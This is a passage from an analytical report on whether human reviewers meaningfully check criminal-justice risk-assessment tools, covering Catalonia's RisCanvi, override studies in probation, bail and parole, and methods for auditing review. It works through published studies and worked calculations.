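Data from a 2014 official report on reoffending help put the 95% in context. The report counted a medium or high rating as a warning and found a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57%. An outside researcher later calculated from the same data that 82% of the warnings had not come true.

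Sensitivity is the share of reoffenders whom the tool had flagged. AlgorithmWatch instead describes the 77% as the share of flagged prisoners who reoffended, which cannot be right if 82% of the warnings did not come true. Eticas' *RisCanvi, an algorithm to predict whether a prisoner will commit a violent* makes a similar mistake, reporting that 42.7% of flagged prisoners did not reoffend. The 42.7% is the false alarm rate, the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool had flagged.

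The three figures together determine how many people reoffended. If p is the share who did, the tool correctly flagged 0.77p of all prisoners and wrongly flagged 0.43(1 − p). The wrong flags were 82% of the total:

0.43(1 − p) / [0.77p + 0.43(1 − p)] = 0.82

Solving this gives a p of about 0.11, or 11%. The table applies the rates to 1,000 prisoners.

| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
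| Rated medium or high | 84 | 383 | 467 |
| Rated low | 25 | 508 | 533 |
| Total | 109 | 891 | 1,000 |

If validators agree with at least 95% of ratings, they change at most 50 of these 1,000. Even if every change lowered the rating of someone who would not reoffend, 333 of the 383 warnings that did not come true would remain.

The evidence in this comparison comes from different years. Camps gave his estimate about eleven years after the tool's introduction, while the 2014 report covered prisoners released in 2010. The department adjusted the cut-offs between those dates. According to Eticas, the RisCanvi figures in that report came from only 410 prisoners. An estimated 45 of them reoffended, so the true sensitivity could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

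When a flagged prisoner does not reoffend, the validator who confirmed the rating also did not necessarily miss a visible error. In the table, 18% of the flagged prisoners reoffended, compared with about 5% of those rated low. A validator who judged from a flagged man's file that he had an 18% chance of reoffending would have been right to confirm a medium rating, even though the man would probably not reoffend. The 383 include many people like him. Only facts that pointed to a lower risk at the time would have justified an override.

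Dribia Data Research found that a breach of leave or sentence followed within six months of only 0.58% of assessments. The full form gave a high-risk rating in about 24% of the assessments that were not followed by a breach. At those rates, about 99% of its high-risk ratings would not be followed by a breach, however carefully anyone reviewed them. Many of the prisoners assessed were never out of prison during the six months, so they could not have committed a breach.

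The result also depends on which ratings count as warnings. The same audit tested the full form's ratings for violent reoffending on people released in 2015, counting only "high" as a warning. Its error rates imply that, of every 1,000 people, about 112 were rated high and 92 of those did not reoffend violently. The share of warnings that did not come true is again 82%, but here 50 well-chosen changes could remove more than half of those false warnings. The tool would also have missed about 54 of the 74 people who did reoffend violently, and a validator who examined only the high ratings would not see those cases.

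### What newer audits add

Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* is a 2024 outside audit of RisCanvi. The auditors interviewed prisoners, lawyers and psychologists and analysed data on about 3,600 people released in 2015. According to Desmarais, they concluded that many staff did not trust the tool, had no training in how it weighted its factors, and were confused about how it arrived at a rating. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, one of RisCanvi's creators, replied that the tool had changed substantially since 2015.

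The audit also concluded that RisCanvi had failed to reduce staff discretion, which is surprising if validators change no more than one rating in twenty. Staff may be using their discretion earlier, by adjusting their answers to get the score they want, as Catalan professionals told Portela and colleagues. The validator then confirms a rating that fits those answers, and the case is recorded as agreement even though staff had in effect overridden the tool before it produced its output.

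The 95% figure doesn't show how common this is. Gemma Galdon Clavell, who runs Eticas, said nobody measured how staff handled the tool's suggestions. Camps's figure is an official's estimate from an interview, and it doesn't show how many changes were harsher or more lenient, how much validators differed, or why they made the changes.

A fuller record could show which validators change unusually few or unusually many assessments. In 2022 RisCanvi affected about 7,700 people. If each person were assessed twice a year, 100 validators would handle about 154 assessments apiece, or three a week. At a 5% override rate, a typical validator would change roughly eight assessments a year, and chance would explain most totals between three and 13. A validator who changed none all year would stand out. The department presumably already has the records needed for this check.

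The record would still omit prisoners without a current rating. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. The department said some had just arrived or were awaiting trial, and others had completed only the short form. This gap matters less for release because Catalan law requires a risk assessment before a prisoner leaves, according to Singh and Castillo.

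In February 2025 the department told Ara that it was recalibrating the algorithm and expected the new version to be working that year. In June 2026 Singh and Castillo still described a tool that often lacked up-to-date training data. New cut-offs would move some prisoners into different bands and could change the override rate even if every validator worked as before, so the department would need to report override rates for the two versions separately.

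### Overrides in probation and supervision

Researchers have much better override records for people on probation or under supervision after prison than for release decisions. An override in these studies moves someone to a different risk level, which determines how closely an officer supervises them. Moving someone to a higher level usually means more meetings and checks, which is much less serious for the person than being refused parole.

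Many of the records come from the Level of Service tools, a family of questionnaires widely used in Canada. Andrés Pueyo told AlgorithmWatch that much of RisCanvi's design comes from one of these tools, which makes them a useful comparison. Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021) studied the Ontario version in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) compared people convicted of sexual offences with others in *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism*.

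The largest study, *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020), analysed 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. Officers had scored them with the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, a tool with 15 items and four risk levels. The paper also summarises smaller studies of adults in Canada (Guay and Parent), young people in Canada (Schmidt and colleagues) and young people in Ohio (McCafferty).

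| Study and group | People | Override rate | Share of overrides that were harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orton and colleagues, Ontario version | 40,539 | 15.4% | 94% |
| Wormith and colleagues, sexual offences | 1,905 | 35.1% | Most |
| Wormith and colleagues, other offences | 24,245 | 15.1% | Most |
| Schmidt and colleagues, sexual offences | 204 | 74% | All |
| Schmidt and colleagues, other offences | 184 | 41.6% | All |
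| Guay and Parent | 3,646 | 6.5% | 39% |
| McCafferty | 11,008 | 7% | Not reported in the summary |
| Cohen and colleagues, federal supervision | 259,571 | 10.6% | 99% |

In most of these groups, officers used overrides almost entirely to make supervision stricter, most often for sexual offences. McCafferty found that override rates varied between Ohio counties, and Orton and colleagues found that they varied with the gender, race and offence of the person being assessed.

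The risk levels that officers set by override generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones. In the federal study, among people whose level an officer had changed, the AUC was 0.67 for the tool's levels and 0.56 for the officers'. McCafferty found a drop in accuracy too small to be statistically significant. In the study by Guay and Parent, accuracy fell among the 237 people whose levels were overridden, even though 144 of the overrides were lenient.

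Some of these researchers had a connection to the tools. Wormith received royalties from one of the Level of Service questionnaires, and two researchers on the federal study worked for the office that administers the federal courts. The results are more convincing because similar patterns appeared with different tools in different countries.

### Rules recorded as overrides

The large fall in AUC in the federal study is weaker evidence about officers' judgment than it seems, because nearly half of the overrides applied a policy on people convicted of sexual offences. Of those overrides, 93% moved the person to the highest level. With almost everyone in this group at the same level, the scale could barely rank them, and its AUC for the group fell to 0.51, barely better than chance. For discretionary overrides, which officers had to justify case by case, the AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.63.

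Under the policy, officers were supposed to supervise these people at the highest level only while they investigated, and then move the less dangerous ones down, according to *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, an earlier study of 58,524 assessments by Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten. Both federal studies used only first assessments, so they included the initial placements at the highest level but not any later moves down.

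The federal courts have since told officers to wait for the investigation before they assign a level. This change in procedure should reduce the number of overrides, but someone who saw only the rate might think officers had become more deferential to the tool.

The earlier study also found that people whom the tool rated low were arrested at about the same rate whether officers moved them to the highest level or left them at low. Within a year, 4.2% of those moved up and 4.0% of those left at low were arrested, compared with 32% of people whom the tool itself rated high.

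Misjudged risk is a simpler explanation for the 4% arrest rate among people whom officers moved from low to high than the possibility that closer supervision prevented arrests. Officers had about three contacts a month with these people and about one with those whose scores they left unchanged. If the officers had correctly identified dangerous people, this supervision could in theory have lowered their arrest rate to 4%. But it would have had to cancel the extra risk almost exactly, and the same pattern appeared among people with moderate scores.

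### What the stated reasons reveal

Federal officers had to write a comprehensive justification for every discretionary override, and a supervisor had to approve it. The 2020 study classified the reasons in 11,502 of these cases. Substance abuse appeared in 25% and mental health problems in 14%. Failure to comply with the rules and a violent history each appeared in 12%. No single reason dominated, and this spread, taken alone, suggests that the officers were thoughtful.

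But more than half of the reasons were facts the tool had already scored, such as substance abuse and criminal history. An officer who raised someone's risk level because of old convictions was counting them twice. The researchers suggest that officers thought the tool gave these facts too little weight. Some of these overrides could also have used private information, since an officer may have known details that a short questionnaire misses, such as how severe an addiction was. The lower AUC suggests that any such information did not make the officers more accurate on average.

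Other reasons had little to do with risk. In 9% of cases, officers mentioned electronic location monitoring, which takes up a lot of their time. They may have chosen a higher supervision level to get credit for that work. An agency that treated these overrides as disagreements with the prediction would look for a fault in the tool that the officers had not reported.

The recorded labels can also be wrong. In the earlier study, 45% of the overrides that officers had filed as discretionary rested on a standard policy ground, such as a sexual offence. The researchers discovered this only by analysing the written explanations.

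### Whether few overrides mean nominal review

Some evidence suggests that Catalonia's validators defer to the tool. On average, two of Singh and Castillo's equally accurate models gave the same classification to 91% of people. The validators reportedly agree with RisCanvi even more often than that, even though they have their own experience and the full form has three levels rather than two. Castillo Ocaranza also reports that the tool tends to be more lenient than human experts. If validators relied on their own judgment, they would probably raise a fair number of ratings.

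Legal scholar Martínez Cristóbal likewise argues that tools such as RisCanvi have led Spanish professionals to disregard their own judgment because of automation bias. Prisoners have little chance to test this argument. AlgorithmWatch reports that appealing a rating would be very difficult because judges regard the prison administration, not the algorithm, as the decision-maker.

Validators could often agree with RisCanvi without deferring to it. They check whether a rating fits the answers, and a fixed formula will usually produce one that does. Most RisCanvi ratings are also low, which makes agreement likely. Suppose a tool rates 90% of people low, and a reviewer who never sees its ratings also rates 90% low. Even if the two sets of ratings were unrelated, they would match in 82% of cases, with both low in 81% and neither low in 1%. Validators with real knowledge of the prisoners should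 agree with the tool more often than that.

Time pressure is also a less obvious explanation in Catalonia than in a bail court. Three assessments a week would give validators time to read each one carefully, unless their other duties take up most of their time.

People who design risk tools would regard a 5% override rate as a sign of good practice. Cohen and colleagues cite recommendations in the field that overrides should not exceed 10% of assessments, or perhaps even 2% to 3%. A critic could take the same 5% as proof that nobody is really reviewing the ratings. Judging either interpretation requires knowing how often the validators would have chosen the same level before they saw the rating. The 95% agreement rate is a good reason to investigate the validators' work, but on its own it is weak evidence that their review is nominal.

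### Why many overrides do not prove careful review

A member of the invented board could override every tenth file without opening any of them and have the same 10% override rate as C. Only the reasons given for the overrides might look odd, and a few stock phrases could disguise that.

In practice, reviewers are more likely to override a score because of the type of offence than because of details of the individual case. In the earlier federal study, officers changed the risk level of 77% of people convicted of sexual offences, by far the highest rate for any type of offence. Officers needed to know only the conviction to make most of these changes, so the high rate is evidence of a policy that a computer could have applied.

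A reviewer can also reject a tool's output out of habit. Utah's bail judges usually made the stricter choice whether or not they had seen the tool's recommendation to release someone, and they could have done so without reading the police officer's account closely.

The direction of overrides can show that review is one-sided even when the override rate looks reasonable. In the 2020 federal study, officers raised the level of about 16% of the people whom the tool rated low, but lowered the level of only 33 people out of about 22,000 whom it rated high, or about 0.15%. Any tool will overrate some people, and Orton and colleagues give the example of someone with a high score who is physically incapacitated. Illness, age or changed circumstances probably justified a lower level for more than 33 of the 22,000, so officers who looked for mistakes in both directions should have found more of them.

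## Whether overrides make decisions better

Reviewers override a risk score when they expect someone to behave better or worse than the tool predicts. After a lenient override, a court can see how the person behaves, but a harsh override at bail or parole keeps the person locked up, so nobody learns whether the reviewer was right.

### The missing outcomes

Suppose a bail judge decides 100 cases and releases 80 people. The tool would also have released 80, but not quite the same ones. A failure is a missed court date or a new arrest before trial.

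| Group | Defendants | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released, and so would the tool | 70 | 9 |
| Judge released, tool would have detained | 10 | 3 |
| Judge detained, tool would have released | 10 | Unknown |
| Judge detained, and so would the tool | 10 | Unknown |

Of the 80 people the judge released, 12 (15%) failed. The tool would have released the 70 in the first row and the ten in the third. Its failure rate would have been 11% if none of those ten had failed and 24% if all ten had. The tool's rate would have been lower than the judge's if fewer than three of the ten had failed, but because of the selective labels problem, the court's records can't show how many would have.

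One shortcut is to assume that detained people would have failed as often as released people with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Stevenson and Doleac made this assumption for Virginia's sentencing tool. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggested that judges who always followed the tool's recommendations would have imposed shorter sentences and sent fewer people to prison, but that reoffending would have risen slightly. The assumption fails if judges detain people because of something the score leaves out, such as a threat described in the police report. The detained people would then be riskier than released people with the same score.

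### What lenient judges reveal

Researchers have a better method when courts assign cases to judges at random. Every judge then receives a similar mix of defendants, so a lenient judge releases many people whom a strict judge would have detained, and researchers can observe what those people do after release.

Suppose researchers look only at defendants whom the tool would release. A strict judge releases 80% of them, and 12% of those released fail. A more lenient judge releases 90%, and 13% fail. If a judge released all of them, researchers could observe the failure rate for the whole group. If no judge is that lenient, researchers can estimate that rate by extending the trend. The failure rate rose by one point as the release rate rose by ten, so it should reach about 14% when everyone is released.

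The last step assumes that the trend continues beyond the most lenient judge. This is a small extrapolation if some judges release nearly everyone, but a large one if even the most lenient judge releases fewer than half.

### Comparing bail judges with their tool

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applied this method to 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool recommended detention in about 16% of cases and release in the rest. Judges overrode 12% of release recommendations and 54% of detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

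The judges generally decided before the hearing, using a written report that included details the tool didn't use. In one example, the tool recommended release with in-person check-ins for a homeless defendant charged with endangering the welfare of children. A pretrial officer recommended a stricter decision, citing a threat to others and signs of mental illness, and noting that the defendant was already on release for similar charges.

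The researchers first compared each judge's failure rate with what the tool's would have been if it had released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. They matched release rates because a judge who releases 90% of defendants will usually see more failures than a tool that releases 80%, even if the judge is just as good at telling who is risky. A judge who differs from the tool's designers only in tolerance for risk will have the same failure rate as the tool in this comparison, so any difference must come from ranking the defendants differently.

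They then estimated the missing outcomes by extending lines across judges, as in the example above. They estimated that if everyone had been released, 13.8% of the defendants the tool recommended releasing would have failed, compared with 14.7% of all defendants. They repeated this at other cut-offs until they had a comparison for every judge's release rate.

Finally, they calculated a difference for each judge:

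effect of the judge's discretion = judge's failure rate − tool's failure rate at the same release rate

A positive number means the judge did worse than the tool. Some judges had few cases, so luck could have made them look good or bad. The researchers adjusted for chance when they estimated how many judges did better than the tool and how many did worse.

On average, the judges' discretion raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the tool and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

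Releasing defendants at random would produce the failure rate of defendants in general, estimated at 14.7%, while 15.9% of the people the judges released failed. By this estimate, the people the judges detained were less likely to fail than the people they released. For every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, of whom 132 failed. Releasing all 1,000 would have led to about 147 failures, so 170 more people would have gone free, with about 15 more failures.

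Some of these figures are more certain than others. The 14.7% could be off by two points in either direction, so the number of extra failures could be anywhere from none to about 35, rather than 15. The share of judges who did worse than the tool is probably between 78% and 100%, but the share who did worse than random selection could be anywhere from about 42% to 97%.

In the abstract of the final version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) again report that 90% of judges underperformed the tool, 10% outperformed it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The 2.4 points and the 69% come from the working paper.

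The working paper also shows how much its estimate depends on random assignment. Without it, the researchers could only have made extreme assumptions about detained defendants, which would have put the share of judges who did worse than the tool anywhere from 0% to 98%. In another check, they extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge, made best- and worst-case assumptions about the remaining defendants, and found that at least 87% of judges still did worse.

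Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for chance. This makes it unlikely that the 10% were just lucky.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues put judges in a weaker group if they had at least a 90% probability of being worse than the tool, and put everyone else in a stronger group. The stronger group therefore included some judges who were neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the tool. The stronger group's average failure rate was 1.5 percentage points below the tool's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it.

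The stronger and weaker judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for people with similar records. The researchers then modeled each group's habits from the recorded facts that the tool used. Following either model would have produced nearly the same failure rate, but the stronger judges did better than their model and the weaker judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that the judges also used information the tool didn't have, which helped the stronger group and misled the weaker one.

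The weaker judges were more likely to detain people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted failure well. They were also more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult and people for whom the pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor, even though both facts did predict failure.

Dramatic cases also affected the weaker judges more. In the four shifts after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points among the weaker judges and did not change significantly among the stronger ones. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

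In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and the defendant's finances. Experience, sex, political party and a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group, but the researchers tested enough characteristics that this difference could be due to chance.

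The groups also set different conditions of release. At the same risk score, the weaker judges imposed money bail about 10 percentage points more often, although the report contained no information about what the defendant could pay. The stronger judges more often ordered supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol. If those conditions reduced misconduct, part of the stronger judges' advantage came from the conditions rather than from better predictions.

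The facts that the researchers could code from the reports explained only about one of the 3.5 points by which the weaker judges fell short. The rest may be due to inconsistency, such as treating similar defendants differently from one day to the next.

### Evidence from New York City's bail courts

The earlier study *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared New York City judges with an algorithm the researchers had built. It also used differences between lenient and strict judges to deal with missing outcomes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that, in simulations from the version published in 2018, the algorithm's choices could have reduced crime by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. "Crime" here mostly meant missed court dates rather than offences such as robbery and assault.

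The judges had particular trouble with high-risk defendants, releasing people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. Stricter judges detained more people at every level of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest defendants.

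A model trained to copy the judges' decisions also did better than the judges. It presumably kept their usual priorities but dropped some of their inconsistency, which fits the pattern among the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city. But the simulations replaced the judges, so they estimate what a court could gain if nobody overrode the algorithm, not the effect of actual overrides.

A judge could also disagree with an algorithm for reasons other than poor prediction, such as a greater fear of releasing someone dangerous. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, looked for decisions that no such preference could explain. He studied the 25 New York City judges with the largest caseloads, who together had decided about 243,000 cases.

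The test compares defendants of the same race and age group. Lenient judges' cases provide an upper limit on how often the people a given judge detained would have missed court. If some of the people that judge released missed court more often than this limit, the judge detained the safer group and released the riskier one. Strictness, leniency, useful private information and preferences based on race or age cannot explain that choice.

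Rambachan found that at least 20% of the 25 judges made such mistakes, mainly with defendants at the two extremes of predicted risk. The version published in 2024 gives the same lower limit, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This figure is compatible with the 90% in the mid-Atlantic city because Rambachan counted only judges whose errors had no permitted explanation, while Angelova and colleagues counted every judge who did worse than the tool by any margin.

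Rambachan also simulated partial automation. An algorithm that took over only the decisions at the extremes, where the mistakes occurred, did at least as well as the judges. One that replaced the judges completely could do better or worse, depending on how society weighs avoiding detention against avoiding missed court dates.

Algorithms do not always make fewer errors than judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in Dane County, Wisconsin, the site of one of the randomised bail trials, the tool's recommendations would have produced more errors than judges made without it. The tool recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have reoffended. Judges who overrode it may have spared defendants unnecessary bail.

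### Low-risk prisoners refused parole

*An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions* (Laqueur and Copus, 2022) is the closest parole study. It examines New York State's parole board between 2012 and 2015, before the board had to explain refusals that departed from its risk scores. The board released about 20% of the people it considered. Laqueur and Copus trained their own algorithm on 4,168 men the board had released, using 91 facts about each, to predict any arrest and any violent felony arrest within three years.

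They estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising either arrest rate, or released the same number of people and roughly halved both arrest rates. In their simulations, the board could have made these gains while also eliminating racial differences in release rates.

Selective labels are a bigger problem in parole decisions than in bail decisions, because parole boards release so few people. If the most lenient board member grants parole to 40% of applicants, researchers cannot observe how that member's other 60% would have behaved if released. Laqueur and Copus also had no record of which members decided each case, so they could not compare lenient members with strict ones.

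Researchers also tested the algorithm on 6,784 men who had been refused parole and later left prison when their sentences expired. It predicted the group's overall arrests accurately but slightly underestimated arrests for violent crimes. The men were older and had served more time when they left, so their arrests are an imperfect guide to how they would have behaved if the board had released them earlier.

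A second check used data from 2017, when the release rate rose to 31%. The extra releases presumably included people the board would have refused in earlier years. This time, the algorithm predicted violent arrests accurately and slightly underestimated non-violent ones.

The researchers repeated their main calculation assuming that every prisoner who was refused parole was twice as risky as the algorithm predicted. The board could still have more than doubled its releases without raising the arrest rates. Private information about the refused prisoners would therefore have to be both very damaging and common to overturn the result.

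But this is only an indirect test of overrides. The board used COMPAS scores, while Laqueur and Copus used their own algorithm to measure how far the board departed from decisions based on risk. Some of those departures may have agreed with COMPAS.

### When an override changes the outcome

Researchers can observe outcomes after both harsh and lenient overrides if everyone is already living in the community. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied people on parole in Georgia who had left prison between 2013 and 2015. A tool gave each person a score from 1 to 10. Scores up to 5 meant standard supervision, 6 to 8 high supervision, and 9 or 10 specialised supervision, the strictest level. Officers could choose a different level.

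The researchers concentrated on 8,352 borderline cases, with scores of 5, 6, 8 or 9.

| Officer's decision | Cases | Rearrested within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the tool | 6,157 | 62% |
| Harsh override | 1,254 | 55% |
| Lenient override | 941 | 63% |

The two override counts, which come from the paper's summary table, are probably swapped. The paper's breakdown by supervision level adds up to 941 harsh overrides and 1,254 lenient ones, and the overall averages in the summary table fit those totals better. For example, the average of 1.84 earlier drug arrests is correct only if the counts are swapped. The rearrest rates are about the same in both tables, so the main comparison still holds.

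After adjusting for differences in criminal history and other facts, Assamidanov and Powell found that harsh overrides were associated with a rearrest rate 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower. Lenient overrides had no significant association with rearrest. They conclude that officers' discretion can reduce reoffending and that officers can sometimes relax supervision safely.

The lower rearrest rate does not establish that the officers predicted well, because stricter supervision may itself have changed what people did. Suppose officers move 100 people to a stricter level and 55 are later rearrested. The same result could arise in two quite different ways:

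| | Rearrests under the tool's level | Rearrests under stricter supervision | Was the officer right about the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision worked | 70 | 55 | Yes, these people were riskier than the average of 62% |
| Supervision did nothing | 55 | 55 | No, these people were safer than average |

The officer in the first row spotted a real danger and reduced it, while the officer in the second gave extra supervision to people who did not need it. The 55 rearrests alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

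Stricter supervision could also affect the figures without changing anyone's behaviour. More frequent checks may uncover more offences and raise the rearrest rate. They may also uncover more broken parole conditions, which could lower the rate because people sent back to prison have less opportunity to be arrested for a new crime.

Assamidanov and Powell argue that the true benefit may be larger than their estimate, because officers chose harsh overrides for people with more serious records. This is only partly right, since these people had more arrests for violence on average but fewer for drugs and property crimes, and were slightly older. They could have had a lower rearrest rate under any level of supervision. The random assignment of officers that the researchers describe does not solve this problem, because each officer still chose whom to override and the main analysis compares those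 people with everyone else.

The study is therefore promising evidence about supervision but weak evidence about officers' predictions. Powell also worked for the Georgia department that supervised these people. Moving low-risk people to the strictest level of federal supervision had no visible benefit.

### Should a less accurate reviewer stop overriding?

Even a perfect estimate of accuracy would not show whether a reviewer should have followed the tool. A parole board may correctly judge a prisoner to be low-risk and still refuse release because it thinks the punishment has been too short for the crime, or because of what a victim has told it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem, in which researchers score a decision on one aim when the person who made it had several.

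A board member may think that a remorseful prisoner is less likely to reoffend. Researchers can test that prediction by checking whether people who express remorse do better after release. Another member may think that a remorseful prisoner deserves mercy whatever the risk, and researchers cannot use rearrest data to disprove that view.

Laqueur and Copus accept that New York's board could lawfully consider more than risk, but argue that their comparison is still useful. Most people who care about retribution also care about public safety, they say, and should want to know how much safety the board gives up to pursue other aims. They add that their estimate evaluates the law as well as the board. State legislators amended that law in 2011 to make rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending central to parole decisions, because they thought the board focused too much on the original crime.

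The objection is much weaker against the findings about bail. By law, the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied could consider only the risk of a missed court date or a new arrest. They had explicit instructions not to detain someone for refusing to admit guilt, for example. A judge who detained people to punish them would have been pursuing an aim the law did not allow, so the extra failures would still count against that judge's decisions.

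The judges might have cared more about some failures, such as violent crimes, than others, such as missed hearings. The researchers checked this by counting only violent arrests, and then weighting each failure by its estimated cost to society. On the weighted measure, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. When the researchers looked separately at groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the tool in each group.

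The reply does not extend to parole or sentencing, where reviewers may have several lawful aims. Angelova and colleagues say that their method is hard to use when judges may pursue more than one aim. For a parole board, their findings are a reason to doubt members who override a score because they think it misjudges the risk, but not members who accept the score and refuse release for another lawful reason.

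Rearrest is also an imperfect measure of reoffending. Police never learn of many crimes, and they arrest some people who did nothing wrong. Suppose two groups of released people commit the same number of drug offences, but police patrol one group's neighbourhood twice as heavily and make twice as many arrests there. A tool trained on those arrests will rate that group as riskier. A judge who treats the two groups as equally risky will be right about their behaviour, but will appear wrong when the decisions are checked against rearrest data.

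Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing outcomes that depend less on policing. Laqueur and Copus looked separately at arrests for violent felonies, where police have less discretion than they do with drug possession. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed hearings, which courts record directly. Biased policing is therefore unlikely to explain why most of the bail judges did worse than their tool. It could explain more of a result based on arrests for minor offences.

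### Real review and accurate review

A reviewer who thinks independently may still predict badly. A judge who follows a good tool's scores without opening a file reviews the case in name only, but may release fewer people who fail than a judge who reads every page and draws the wrong conclusions.

Most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city fit the second description. They rejected more than half of the detention recommendations, and their decisions reflected their own views about addresses, phone numbers and recent violent cases. Many of those views made their decisions worse. An auditor who looked only at override rates could barely have told the weaker judges from the stronger ones.

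Manchanda, Chen and colleagues found something similar in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), which studied 21 magistrates who decided bail for misdemeanours in Harris County, Texas. Simple rules could reproduce most of each magistrate's decisions. The researchers read the hearing records for a sample of the decisions that no such rule could explain. Every one involved an error in the data, a charge from outside the county, or a detail of the case that the data lacked. The magistrates had apparently noticed something that a program using the same data would have missed.

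But two different magistrates made the same decision in similar cases only about 55% of the time, while a single magistrate did so about 76% of the time. The result could therefore depend largely on which magistrate was on duty, even when a defendant got careful, individual attention. The study did not measure what defendants did after release, so it cannot show which magistrates made better decisions.

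Outside pressure can make reviewers follow a tool more closely without making them more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. The judges soon returned to their usual behaviour, and failure rates changed little.

Nominal review and inaccurate review need different remedies. More time and clearer authority may help a parole board member who signs whatever the tool proposes, but they could give a judge who relies on misleading facts more opportunities to make mistakes. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving such judges regular feedback about which characteristics were common among released people who later failed. They also suggest adding to the tool the facts that the best judges use, and instructing judges not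 to set money bail without considering what the defendant can afford.

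## How to test whether a review is real

An agency can test whether its reviewers really make the decisions by first checking their legal powers and working records, which takes little effort. It can then run experiments, such as hiding the score or giving reviewers test files with a wrong score. It needs several of these checks because no single one reliably distinguishes a careful reviewer from a careless one.

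### Powers and access

An auditor should first find out whether reviewers can depart from the tool's score. They may have that authority on paper but not in practice, so the auditor should follow a sample of overrides through to the final decision. If reviewers tried to override the tool 20 times last year and supervisors reversed 18 of those decisions, the reviewers have little real power.

The auditor can test access just as easily by sitting beside a reviewer and asking them to open the records behind a score, such as the conviction list and the prison conduct reports. A reviewer who cannot open them has no way to discover that a conviction belongs to someone else.

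These checks can prove that a review is nominal. In Louisiana, for example, parole board members cannot release a prisoner with a moderate risk score, however carefully they read the file. Passing the checks does not prove that a review is real, because reviewers may have powers they never use.

### Time and files opened

Case-management software can record which documents a reviewer opened, how long each was open, and when the reviewer entered a decision. If a reviewer opens a 200-page dossier for the first time and refuses parole 40 seconds later, the reviewer did not read it on screen, though the auditor still has to rule out a paper copy.

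Workload figures are a rougher guide. Tasmania's parole board dealt with 724 matters in 31 meetings in 2024–25, or about 23 per meeting, according to annual report figures in Novaknown's *Court Invalidates Susan Neill-Fraser's Parole Speech Ban Backed by Nonexistent Cases* (2026). If each meeting lasted six hours, each matter would get about 16 minutes. That would be too little time to read a long dossier, but members may read the papers beforehand, and some matters are routine.

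Comparing how one reviewer treats files with different scores is more useful than looking for a long reading time, which proves little because a file can stay open unread. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on files rated high risk and two minutes on files rated low risk is likely to miss dangers that the tool did not flag.

### A blind baseline

The auditor can use live cases to measure how members decide without the score. In a random sample of cases, members read the file, interview the prisoner and record a provisional decision before they see the score. Staff must first remove the score from any report that quotes it. The test disadvantages nobody, because members still have the score when they make the final decision.

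Writing down a first answer may influence the final one, so the auditor should compare the provisional decisions with decisions in other cases where members saw the score from the start.

A large gap in agreement shows that the score is changing decisions, but not whether it is improving them. A small gap is less conclusive, because experienced board members may have learned to imitate the tool.

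### Response to wrong scores

The best evidence on how officials respond to wrong scores in real cases comes from child welfare. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, staff saw a score from 1 to 20, based on each child's estimated chance of removal from home or of another report. When the removal score was 18 or more, the software labelled the investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

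A fault made some database queries return zero when the records contained something else. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were too low or too high. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared the ones staff had seen with the correct ones.

Staff chose to investigate 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of the cases given that label by mistake. The 66% includes the mislabelled cases, so the gap between correctly labelled and mislabelled cases was wider than nine points.

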